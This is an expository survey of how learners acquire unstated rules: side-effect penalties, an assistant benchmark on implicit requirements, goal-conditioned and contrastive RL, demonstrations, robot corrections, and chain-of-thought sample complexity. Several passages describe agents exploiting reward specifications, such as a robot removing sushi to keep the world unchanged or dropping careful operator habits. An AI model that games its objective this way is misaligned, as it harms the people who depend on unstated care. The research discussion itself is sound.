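A robot can't hold an attribute constant if it doesn't represent that attribute, so researchers tried penalising change in general. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the learner receives its ordinary reward minus β times a measure of how much the world differs from some baseline. The aim is for a robot to walk around a vase, since the detour takes little effort, but still break eggs when someone asks for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

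The choice of baseline can create strange incentives. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the robot tries to stop other people from changing anything. In one test it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the robot, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt will then put the vase back on the belt. It does this because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and by taking delayed effects into account.

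They measured change by how many states the robot could no longer easily reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used a broader measure, which they call attainable utility preservation:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Each Qᵢ is the most the robot could go on to earn under some auxiliary reward, so the penalty is high if an action greatly changes what the robot could achieve. The auxiliary rewards can be random, and in small grid worlds five were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it.

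Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total of the Qᵢ for doing nothing and multiply it by a weight λ. Reaching the goal ends the task, after which the robot can earn nothing under any auxiliary reward, so the scaled penalty for reaching it is λ. The goal is worth 1, so the robot never finishes if λ is above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method offered no principled way to choose λ. Its own method adjusts λ during operation to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes, which requires some way of recognising a bad outcome.

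General penalties on side effects also discourage changes that people want. Shah and colleagues tested this with a toy train that stops unless somebody gives it a new battery. The stated reward covered only reaching a door, although the owner also wanted the train to keep running. Two robots were penalized for using up the battery, so they let the train stop. A third robot inferred what the owner wanted from the state of the room, where one battery was gone and the train was running, and supplied the next battery.

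These penalties don't help with the red cell either, because the robot calculates them from the effects of its actions, which are the same whether or not the rule exists. The penalties can protect things that are hard to restore, like vases, but they don't protect privacy if a robot can read a letter and put it back.

### Prior knowledge in language models

Language models start with much stronger priors about what people object to, because their training text often mentions broken plates and private letters. A rule that nobody stated for this task may appear elsewhere in that text. The model may therefore be right on its first attempt, but the argument about the two worlds still applies, because trial and error can't correct a model that starts with the wrong prior.

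Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested this with 205 simulated requests to an assistant on an iPhone, each with requirements that the user doesn't mention.

| Category | Scenarios | Request | Unstated requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb (during a medical appointment) | Let emergency contacts through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files without a backup |
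| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward an email thread to a new vendor | Remove internal comments about pricing |
| Accessibility | 33 | Set up a video call (for a user with poor sight) | Use larger text and high contrast |

One language model simulates the phone according to a written specification, and another checks the result against a list of criteria. The assistant sees the request and the available actions but not the criteria. The instructions for generating scenarios specify that wrong actions should succeed without warning, so many of the requirements are unenforced rules.

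In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. If an assistant only paired and connected the AirPods, the phone would report no error, but each person would hear only one stereo channel, and the right earbud would be much louder than the left because the balance is set to 0.85. OpenAI's GPT-5 connected the AirPods, read the audio settings, switched to mono and moved the balance to 0.5. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so GPT-5 then pressed play, and it met all four criteria. Any assistant could have read the settings, but knowing that they mattered required some idea of what it is like to share earphones.

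Of the 16 models in the study, GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios and 72.7% of the criteria on average. Newer versions weren't always better, since GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios and GPT-5.1 only 20.5%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found that models often acted without looking around first, left out related settings, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

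A later ranking of 30 models, Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence*, puts Claude Opus 4.6 first with 53.2%. More reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 18.2 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 5.1. Developers have released several generations of models since, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

They also understate how often even the older models would handle an ordinary request correctly, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026), a newer test, has more than 8,000 questions in which the user asks for the wrong thing, such as how to thicken frosting that slides off cupcakes when the problem is that the cupcakes are still too warm.

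*Implicit Intelligence* didn't let its assistants ask the user anything, because many automated assistants work in the background. When a user is available, an assistant can ask whether an old file matters before deleting it, but it still needs enough prior knowledge to suspect that the file might matter.

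## Learning from a goal alone, and what demonstrations add

A learner can discover a task's preconditions by trial and error. But if the goal is far away, nearly every early attempt fails and earns the same reward, so the learner can't improve by comparing them.

*Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* trains a policy π(a | s, g), which takes the state s and the desired goal g as inputs. One network can then learn to reach many goals, and what it learns about a nearby goal may help it reach a distant one.

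*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) shows the difficulty with a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a particular pattern, and the reward is −1 on every step until the bits match it. Forty bits have about 1.1 trillion patterns, and an attempt of 40 flips passes through at most 41 of them. With more than 40 bits, standard algorithms are bound to fail because they never receive any reward other than −1.

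### Counting a failure as a success elsewhere

*Hindsight Experience Replay* addresses this problem by changing the goal after the attempt. Suppose the learner aimed for pattern g and ended at a different pattern, s_T. It stores the attempt once with the original goal, as a failure, and again with s_T as the goal, as a success. The second copy contains information about how to reach s_T. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, the learner can use that information when it next aims for something similar. The learning algorithm has to be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

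Hindsight relabelling gives the learner more successes but no new rules. If a walker on the five-by-five grid crosses the red centre cell and stops short of the corner, the relabelled attempt counts as a perfect example of how to reach the cell where the walker stopped.

Relabelling also helps only with states the learner already reaches. As Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wish You Were Here*, a learner on a long task may get very good at reaching places near its starting point and never complete the task. One of their four tasks was to insert a 3.5 mm headphone-type plug with two robot arms. The researchers took the hindsight goals from states in successful demonstrations, so the learner got credit for reaching stages of a procedure known to work. On most of the tasks, this reduced the number of demonstrations needed by about a factor of ten.

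They also found that a single goal state was too narrow a description of success. A plug can be very close to the recorded final position and still not be in the socket. Their program therefore kept a growing collection of final states from successful attempts and drew its goals from that.

### Learning which states lead to which

Contrastive reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts. The learner takes a state s and action a from its records, and a state s₁ that came some steps later in the same attempt. It mixes s₁ with other recorded states, s₂ to s_N, and learns to pick out the one that followed s and a.

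One network, φ, turns the state and action into a list of numbers, and another, ψ, does the same for each candidate. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, written φ(s, a) · ψ(sⱼ). Apart from a small term that keeps the scores in check, training maximises the average of

log [ exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(s₁)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(sⱼ)) ]

which is the logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the right candidate. This formula contains no reward. After training, the score measures how much more often a state follows the action than it turns up in general. A state that follows ten times as often as usual has a score of log 10, or about 2.3. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for the goal.

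### One goal and no reward

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, tested how well this method worked with almost no guidance. They gave each learner one observation of the finished task, such as a block in the correct bin, but no reward, demonstrations or easier goals to practise on. Three of the four tasks used a simulated robot arm, and the other was a spiral maze.

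To measure the difficulty, they first let a program choose actions at random. It never succeeded in 75 million steps on any of the arm tasks, or in 40 million steps in the maze. The contrastive learner succeeded for the first time after roughly 3,000 to 16,000 attempts, depending on the task:

| Task | Random actions | First success, average of five training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | None in 600,000 attempts | Attempt 3,197 |
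| Move a block to another bin | None in 600,000 attempts | Attempt 9,329 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | None in 600,000 attempts | Attempt 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | None in 400,000 attempts | Attempt 11,724 |

The learner aimed for the final goal in every attempt, though it also used other recorded states as goals when it updated its policy. It did better than a version that practised on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach had expected it to do badly, because the scores for a goal that the learner has never reached should be meaningless. A standard algorithm rarely reached the goal, whether it used hindsight relabelling or a detailed reward for progress.

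On the arm tasks, the learner first learned to move its hand around, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and direct it. This order came from the tasks themselves and not from a person, since the arm can't push a block it hasn't reached or lift one without closing its gripper. Some of what the learner did along the way had little to do with the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. Later in training, it could also recover from mistakes, such as by bending down to grasp the peg again after dropping it. A learner that only copied flawless demonstrations would have had no chance to learn this.

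All the training runs solved the arm tasks, but in different ways. In the bin task, one run learned to push the block against the wall of its bin and flick it into the other bin, which Liu, Tang and Eysenbach call "push and flick". Another learned to "gently pick" the block by grasping it, lifting it and dropping it softly. A third used either method, depending on how close the block was to the wall. The runs had the same goal and differed only in their random starting values.

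So the learners recovered the preconditions but not a particular way of doing the task. The goal doesn't favour picking over flicking, because the block ends up in the same place either way. The test counted an attempt as a success if the block was close enough to its target at any moment, however it got there. The method doesn't matter for a plastic block, but a person would want a full teacup moved gently, and whether the robot did so would depend on which training run the developer happened to keep.

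### Why the learner explores

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach could not explain why their learner explored so well. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced this exploration to the lists of numbers that ψ produces. They proved that, under an assumption about what training achieves, the policy behaves as if it were rewarded for visiting states whose lists resemble the goal's.

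At the start, all the lists are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. As the learner visits states, contrastive training has to tell them apart. What their lists have in common doesn't help with this, so training removes it. But that common part is also what made these states resemble the goal. Places the learner has already searched now resemble the goal less, so it moves on to places it hasn't seen. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route come to resemble the goal again, and the learner keeps using that route.

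Bastankhah and colleagues tested this explanation in mazes. When they moved a partly trained learner close to the goal, it went to the nearest region that resembled the goal, even if a shorter path led to the goal itself. When they edited the lists for a patch of floor to match the goal's, the learner detoured to the patch. The mechanism doesn't depend on neural networks, since it also appeared in a version that stored each state's list in a table. Replacing the lists with a single similarity number for each pair of states made the search about 100 times longer.

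One of their tasks was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three places and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The simulated puzzle doesn't allow that move, so the learner could solve it from the goal alone. With a wooden set, where a player can easily cheat, the same learner would have no reason to follow the rule if it were given only a picture of the finished stack.

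Bastankhah and colleagues also made a safety-aware version for a maze with four rooms. They chose one room and set the list for every state in that room to the exact opposite of the goal's list. The learner avoided the room during and after training, and found other ways to the goal.

The experimenters had to say which room was forbidden, just as they would have with a penalty for entering it. Ruling out flicking the block would be harder, because the rule would depend on speed rather than location. Somebody would have to decide how fast is too fast, and the state would have to include the block's speed.

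Some added information can make even preconditions easier to learn. In *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) studied why contrastive learners have trouble with tasks that depend on contact. In air hockey, the robot can influence the puck only during a brief hit. Few of the recorded pairs of states capture that moment, and if the learner misjudges the hit, it can't correct the puck's path afterwards. Shen and colleagues had the learner practise more on states where the paddle was about as far from the puck as it would be in a hit, a distance they set by hand. A real robot trained this way in simulation hit its targets 60% of the time, compared with 25% before.

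### Adding demonstrations to a reward

A demonstration can show a learner both the steps of a task and the manner of doing them. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) compared learning with and without demonstrations on a simulated hand with 24 joints. The hand had to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail. With no demonstrations and a reward only for success, it learned nothing on three of the four tasks.

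Rajeswaran and colleagues then wrote detailed rewards for progress, which took careful work. One algorithm could now do all four tasks, but it moved strangely. It held the hammer in an odd grip, used its wrist unnaturally to unlatch the door, and picked up the ball with its fingers in a position they call "socially unacceptable". The detailed rewards measured progress and did not account for whether the movements looked natural.

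Their own method used 25 demonstrations per task and rewarded only success. It first trained a policy to copy the demonstrations, which usually wasn't enough on its own. After this step, the hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Reinforcement learning then improved the policy, with an extra term that pulled it towards the demonstrated actions. The table shows how many hours of robot time each method would have needed to reach a 90% success rate.

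| Task | Detailed reward, no demonstrations | Reward for success, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Move a ball | 98 | 5.8 |
| Hammer a nail | 50 | 6.1 |
| Open a door | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Turn a pen | 96 | 3.3 |

The pen task shows the largest saving, but its demonstrations didn't come from people. The researchers had found the pen too hard to handle in virtual reality, so they took the demonstrations from a program that had trained for a long time on a detailed reward. The 3.3 hours don't include that training.

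The policies trained with demonstrations also produced movements that looked more human, and they worked better with objects of unfamiliar size and weight. Rajeswaran and colleagues judged naturalness by watching the movements, since they had no way to measure it.

The reason the human manner lasted is less obvious. The weight on the demonstrations shrank by 5% with each update, so after 50 updates it was about 8% of its original value. By then the policy succeeded close to 90% of the time on most tasks. Normal and strange grips probably received the same reward, so once the hand had learned the normal grip, the reward didn't favor changing it. If following a rule reduces the reward, though, the learner has a growing incentive to break it as the weight on the demonstrations fades.

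### Corrections on real robots

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robot arms with a system called HIL-SERL. An operator typically gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck or runs into trouble. The robot gets a reward when a classifier detects from the camera images that the task is complete.

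The system succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks, such as fitting a memory card into a computer and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%, in most cases with the same amount of human help. For most tasks, the imitation method was a version of DAgger in which the human takes control instead of labelling states afterwards.

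To find out what the human data contributed, Luo and colleagues removed parts of it on three tasks. The table shows success rates.

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 29% | 41% | 46% |

Demonstrations were enough for flipping, where a person can't practically step in. For the dashboard, which two arms have to work together to lift and fit, even 200 demonstrations were useless without corrections. Similarly, Ross and colleagues' learner, whose karts fell, needed help in the situations its own actions led to.

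HIL-SERL treats demonstrations and corrections as further experience of which actions lead to success. It doesn't reward the robot for resembling the human, so the robot can drop any human habit that doesn't help. This is useful when the operator is needlessly slow. The robot took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation, because the discount on later rewards favours speed. But if an operator moves slowly out of care for something the reward doesn't cover, the robot will learn to speed up there too.

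Luo and colleagues used separate measures to make the robot take some of that care. The robot could still succeed if it opened and closed its gripper for no reason, so they added a small penalty for using the gripper. For tasks involving contact, they used a hand-designed controller to limit how hard the robot could push, which protected the parts while the robot experimented.

Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, went further in this direction. Their robot plugs in industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. Engineers scripted the approach and the final steps, so the robot learned only the insertion, during which it could move in two directions and rotate. The controller limited force to 30 newtons in free space and 5 on contact. If a connector can survive rough treatment, a robot could press too hard and still plug it in, but the force limit prevents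 this.

After three hours of training, the results were as follows:

| Method | Success | Seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 3.5 |
| Imitation with the same scripted structure | 80% | 7.4 |
| HIL-SERL, without the structure | 65% | 7.4 |
| No live corrections | 45% | 7.5 |
| No corrections or demonstrations | 35% | 7.9 |
| On-policy algorithm, no corrections or demonstrations | 5% | 8.8 |
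| Random actions | 5% | 8.9 |

The on-policy algorithm can learn only from what its current policy does, and it was no better than chance. The evaluation used 20 attempts, so the gap between 45% and 35% is only about two successes, too small to show much about the value of demonstrations on their own. The 35% is still striking next to the zeros for HIL-SERL without human data. The tasks were different, but the scripted structure probably supplied much of what demonstrations provide elsewhere, because an engineer had already worked out the order of the steps.

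The full system was also faster than the human expert, who took 4.5 seconds. People using the control device tended to line up one direction at a time, while the robot learned to adjust all directions at once.

### Robot results from 2026

Many robot developers now start with a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), if the model can't do a task well enough, the developers fine-tune it on human demonstrations until it succeeds about 40% of the time. They then train it with reinforcement learning, with an operator available to correct the robot and reduce exploration.

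An operator's corrections aren't always good examples. A humanoid robot's whole body and fingers are hard to control remotely, and a robot that only copies the operator can learn their hesitations and mistakes. *ROVE* (2026) therefore uses experience of mixed quality to estimate how valuable different behaviours are, then uses that estimate to improve the robot's policy.

*BEE* (2026) uses agreement among human corrections to decide how closely a robot must follow them. If operators always hold a plug at the same angle but bring it in at different speeds, the robot has to stay close to their angle but can choose its own speed. With equal amounts of practice data, this method averaged 91.2% success, while two other methods averaged 57.5% and 42.1%. Agreement between operators is a reasonable clue to which parts of their technique matter. Relying on it could preserve an unenforced rule that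 training on reward alone would erode, but it would also preserve a shared habit with no purpose, like always using the left slot of the toaster.

Another approach is to base the reward partly on how a person does the task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHORD, an NVIDIA system that rewards a robot for moving an object as a person did. The robot also gets a reward if its fingers could push and twist the object in the same directions as the person's could, and a penalty for touching the object when the person didn't. Its fingers don't have to be in the same places as the person's, which helps because robot hands have a different shape.

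CHORD succeeded on 82% of 1,831 simulated tasks, where success meant keeping the object within 15 cm and 40 degrees of its demonstrated path. In a test on 60 tasks, one measure of success fell from 0.89 to 0.61 without the reward for contact. Some policies also worked on a real robot. CHORD keeps much more of the demonstration than HIL-SERL does, but it can't distinguish the contacts the person needed from incidental ones.

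### What free resets hide

The single-goal experiments took place in simulation, where each new attempt starts with the block back in its bin and the arm back in position. In a real workshop, a person or machine has to put them back. If each reset took ten seconds, the 15,895 resets needed to reach the first success on the peg task would take 44 hours. *BEE* describes free exploration as impractical on real robots, so it relies on human corrections. Luo and colleagues scripted a reset movement for some tasks and had a person reset the others, while Stranghöner and colleagues built the reset into the robot's program.

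Simulators can also run many copies of a robot at once. Mosbach, Moraw and Behnke (2022), in *Accelerating Interactive Human-like Manipulation Learning with GPU-based Simulation and High-quality Demonstrations*, ran 16,384 simulated robots in parallel, for a total of 524 million steps per training run. At their rate of 30 steps a second, a single real robot would need about 200 days of continuous practice to take that many steps, while the simulator could run them in under seven hours for the task of pouring from a cup.

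Some simulated training depends on resets like CHORD's, which start many attempts from the middle of a demonstration, with the object already in the air or half turned. Davchev and colleagues note that this kind of reset would be difficult to achieve on a real robot.

Resets also remove the consequences of mistakes. If the robot in the experiment by Mosbach and colleagues spills the cup, it can't recover and the attempt fails, but the next attempt begins with a full cup and a clean table. The robot learns not to spill because spilling makes the pour fail, but it has no reason to avoid knocking over a second cup that isn't part of the task.

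On a real table, the second cup would stay broken. That might turn an unenforced rule into a precondition, for example if the robot needed the cup for its next job. But a robot that counts only the reward within each attempt wouldn't learn this even from real breakages, because the loss comes after the attempt has ended. To learn it, the robot would have to count reward across attempts, and the developers would have to let it break some cups.

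## How much harder learning is without the steps

In the single-goal experiments, a simulated robot arm made nearly 16,000 attempts before it first put the peg in the hole. It had to find the steps as well as perform them. For some simpler tasks, one can calculate how many fewer attempts or examples a learner needs when somebody gives it the steps.

### A maze with 20 forks

Suppose a corridor forks 20 times, and at each fork a learner goes left or right. Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ends has a reward. Every corridor looks different, but the learner can't tell from its appearance where it leads. After each try, the learner goes back to the start.

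A learner with only the reward has to check the ends one by one, which takes about 524,000 tries on average if it never repeats one. Identifying the right route takes 20 bits of information, one for each fork. An early failed try provides only about 0.0000014 bits, because it rules out just one of about a million ends.

Now suppose the learner has one recording of the corridors an expert passed through, without the expert's actions. It can't just copy the expert, because it doesn't know which turn leads to which corridor, but it can check each turn as it makes it. If it goes left at the first fork and the next corridor isn't the one in the recording, it starts again, knowing to go right there. Each wrong guess uses up one try, so the learner needs 11 tries on average, and 21 at worst, to get through all 20 forks.

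A designer can get the same result without a recording by paying the learner in each correct corridor. A missing payment reveals a wrong turn just as a mismatch with the recording does. Even one payment helps a great deal:

| Help in addition to the final reward | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| None | About 524,000 |
| One milestone reward, after 10 forks | 1,024 |
| Three milestone rewards, one every 5 forks | 63 |
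| A milestone reward after every fork | 11 |
| A recording of the corridors | 11 |
| A recording of the corridors and the turns | 1 |

The designer has to know the steps of a task to decide which ones to reward. Milestone rewards are therefore a way of writing down the procedure, and developers use them for long tasks, such as finding diamonds in the game Minecraft.

Every step in this maze is a precondition, since any wrong turn makes the try fail. If the maze had a second end with the same reward, but people thought it wrong to go there, more tries wouldn't help the learner choose between the two. A recording of a competent person doing the task would guide the learner to the acceptable end, and so would milestone rewards if the designer put them on that route.

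In *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result. They constructed tasks with T steps, two actions and 2ᵀ − 1 states. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs at least on the order of 2ᵀ/ε² tries to have more than a two-in-three chance of finding a policy within ε of the best. An algorithm given one recording of the states an optimal expert visited can find the best policy with certainty after a number of tries proportional to T.

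Sun and colleagues point out that they designed these tasks for the proof. In most real tasks, failures are more informative than in the maze. The robot arm, for example, could learn something from an attempt that only nudged the peg. The theorem shows how bad learning from reward can get, which may be far worse than on an ordinary task.

Their own imitation method, FAIL, also learns from states without actions, and it works on a much wider range of tasks. It trains a separate policy for each step, so that the learner's states at that step resemble the expert's. They compared it with a version of GAIL, an established imitation method, that matches only the average over the whole run and so loses the order of the states. FAIL did much better on two simulated reaching tasks that gave a reward only for success. On a swimming task with twice as many steps, GAIL did better in some of the tests,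 probably because FAIL has to learn so many policies.

### When training can't use the information in the answers

The same question arises in supervised learning, where a learner studies solved examples instead of exploring. A teacher can give only the final answers or include the intermediate results.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies a task called *subset parity*. The input is a string of d bits. Only half of the positions matter, and the learner doesn't know which. The correct answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even.

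For example, suppose the input is 10110001 and the positions that matter are 1, 3, 4 and 7. Those positions hold 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is "odd". The intermediate labels give the parity of smaller groups. Positions 1 and 3 hold an even number of 1s, positions 4 and 7 hold an odd number, and combining the two parities gives the answer.

Without the labels, a learner that has three of the four positions right still does no better than chance, giving the correct answer on exactly half of all inputs. Neural networks learn by making small changes that reduce their errors, but here small changes have almost no effect on the errors. With the labels, the learner can work on one pair of positions at a time. For 40 bits there are only 780 pairs, compared with about 138 billion ways to choose 20 positions.

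Wies and colleagues proved that with intermediate labels, a simple recurrent network can learn the task from a number of examples and training updates that is polynomial in d, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of d. Without those labels, gradient-based training needs exponentially many. As in behavioural cloning, the network sees correct earlier steps during training but must rely on its own steps afterwards, and the proof bounds the resulting errors in the same way.

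But the answers alone contain enough information to find the positions. Each random example has a 50% chance of ruling out any given wrong choice of positions. After 50 examples of the 40-bit task, the chance that any wrong choice still fits them all is less than 1 in 8,000. A program can find the right choice quickly by treating each example as an equation and solving the equations together. The gap in this task is therefore computational and specific to a particular way of training.

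For other tasks, no efficient method can make up for the missing steps. Wies and colleagues showed that with enough intermediate labels, a network can learn any function that a program can compute in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some of these functions, no polynomial-time algorithm that learns from answers alone can do even slightly better than guessing.

### How many examples a learner needs

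A *statistical* gap is one that remains even for a learner with unlimited computing power, because the examples contain too little information. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to measure this gap for systems that produce text one token at a time.

In this framework, an unknown rule f takes a string of tokens and produces the next token. Starting from a prompt x, the process adds f(x) to the end and repeats this with the longer string, for T steps in total. The T new tokens are the *chain of thought*, and the last one is the answer. The learner knows a class of possible rules that includes f. It receives random prompts, either with the full chains or with only the answers, and then must answer new prompts.

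If the class contains a finite number of rules, |F|, the answers alone are nearly always enough. Joshi and colleagues proved that

n = (2/ε)(log|F| + log(1/δ))

examples are sufficient for an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the chain doesn't appear in this formula. It also applies to subset parity, which again shows that the difficulty there is computational.

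Most classes of interest are infinite, and for these researchers use the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the rules in a class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For a class with VC dimension d, Joshi and colleagues showed that a learner with full chains needs a number of examples that grows no faster than d log T. If the learner sees only the answers, the number can grow as fast as dT, and for some classes this growth is unavoidable.

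These results depend on the same rule producing every token. If each step has its own rule, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T, even when the learner sees full chains. Foster and colleagues found a similar difference in behavioural cloning between using one network for all steps and using a separate policy for each.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removed the remaining dependence on length by showing that, for any class with a finite VC dimension, the number of full chains a learner needs doesn't grow with T. If the learner sees only the answers, the number of examples it needs can grow with T at essentially any rate from constant to linear, depending on the class.

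A class of rules used in the proof makes the difference easy to see. Each rule has its own endless sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of the sequence, the rule produces the next bit, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sequence starts with 100 zeros and continues with random bits, the prompts are strings of 1 to 100 zeros, and each chain has 100 steps. The answer to a prompt of k zeros is then bit number k + 100.

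A learner that sees only this answer learns one bit of the sequence, while one that sees the full chain learns bits k + 1 to k + 100, which include the answers to all the shorter prompts. After nine random examples, the learner that sees full chains can answer about 90% of new prompts and guesses the rest, so it is wrong about 5% of the time. The learner that sees only answers is wrong about 46% of the time. If the sequence starts with 1,000 zeros and there are 1,000 prompts and 1,000 steps, the full-chain learner is still wrong about 5% of the time, but the answer-only learner is wrong almost 50% of the time.

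Hanneke and colleagues got slower growth by restricting where ones can appear in the sequence. For example, if ones can appear only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or at those positions all shifted by the same amount, the number of answers needed grows with the square root of T. A chain 100 times as long requires only 10 times as many answers.

Their bound for full chains doesn't depend on their length, but it can still be very large for a complicated class. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found the best possible rate, which is no worse than for learning to predict a single token. Its method is far too slow to use, because it has to consider every chain that any rule in the class could produce, again for each new prompt.

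Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same rate for binary tokens with a simple method. They train several models, each on a random resample of the chains, and let the models vote on every token. A single model that fits all the training chains may still make a mistake somewhere in a new chain, especially a long one. But different models tend to go wrong at different steps, so most of them are usually right at each step. For 95% confidence, 16 models are enough for chains of 1,000 steps, and 26 for chains of a million.

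### How much a chain of steps reveals

Some chains are more informative than others. If a teacher's notes have nothing to do with the answer, reading them won't help. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how well chains distinguish the correct rule h* from a wrong rule h:

I(h*, h) = −log P(h* and h give the same chain and the same answer)

The probability P is over random prompts. For a target error rate ε, the *CoT information* I(ε) is the smallest value of I(h*, h) among rules h in the class whose answers are wrong more than ε of the time. This is the value for the wrong rule that is hardest to detect.

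A wrong rule fits one random example with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), and m examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). Adding up these chances for all the rules in a finite class H gives the number of examples that are enough:

m = (log|H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

When the learner sees only answers, ε replaces I(ε) in the formula. Suppose a class contains a million rules, and the hardest wrong rule to detect gives a wrong answer to 1% of prompts but a different chain for half of all prompts. The CoT information is then log 2, or about 0.69. For 95% confidence, the learner needs about 25 examples with full chains or about 1,700 with answers only.

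The CoT information is never smaller than ε, so chains can't hurt as long as some rule in the class produces both the chains and the answers. Without such a rule they can hurt. For example, a class might contain a rule that gets every answer right but none that produces the teacher's steps. Every rule then fits the chains equally badly, so a learner matching complete examples has no reason to choose the one that gets the answers right. It would do better to learn from the answers alone. A robot could have this problem if its hand can't make the movements that a person demonstrated.

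All these results assume that the rule always produces the same token from the same text. Language models usually choose the next token at random according to a set of probabilities, so even a full chain shows only one sampled token at each step. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) extend the theory to such rules and measure how closely the learner estimates the probability of each final answer.

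For any class of random rules, a learner that sees only answers needs at most about T/ε times as many examples as a learner that sees full chains, provided the learner that sees chains must meet a somewhat stricter accuracy target. Some classes require a factor this large.

Doron-Arad and colleagues also worked out a specific case, in which the rule calculates the probability of the next token from a weighted sum of the last d tokens. For chains of d² steps, the learner needs roughly d/ε full chains or d²/ε final answers. When d is 100, it needs about a hundred times as many answers as chains, ignoring logarithmic factors.

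This case also has a computational gap. A polynomial-time algorithm can learn the rule from full chains, but no such algorithm can learn it from answers alone if parity is hard to learn when some answers are randomly wrong. Ordinary parity was easy because it could be learned by solving equations, and random errors make that method fail.

### When a reward at the end is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compare *process supervision*, which gives the learner a reward for each step, with *outcome supervision*, which gives it only the total at the end. If the recorded data cover the relevant behaviour, the extra data needed for outcome supervision grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

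Their method works out the reward for each step from the totals. Suppose a learner chooses A or B and then C or D. In the recordings, B then C earned 7, A then D earned 4, and B then D earned 1. The last two differ only in the first choice, so A is worth 3 more than B. The first and last differ only in the second choice, so C is worth 6 more than D. A then C should therefore earn 10, although nobody recorded that combination. With more data, the learner looks for the step rewards whose sums come closest to the recorded totals, then trains on them as if somebody had supplied them.

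For a policy π, the error in its estimated total reward is at most a constant times

T^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recordings and |R| is the number of possible reward functions. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often π takes an action in a state to how often the recordings show that action there. If the recordings show every such action at least a tenth as often as π takes it, C is at most 10, even if they contain none of π's complete trajectories.

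Much of the disagreement with the earlier results comes from different uses of the word "outcome". In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, the learner sees every state and action in both cases and lacks only the reward for each step when it learns from outcomes. Hanneke and colleagues studied learners that see a prompt and an answer but not the steps between them. Losing the rewards for the steps can therefore make learning only a little harder, even where losing the steps themselves makes it much harder.

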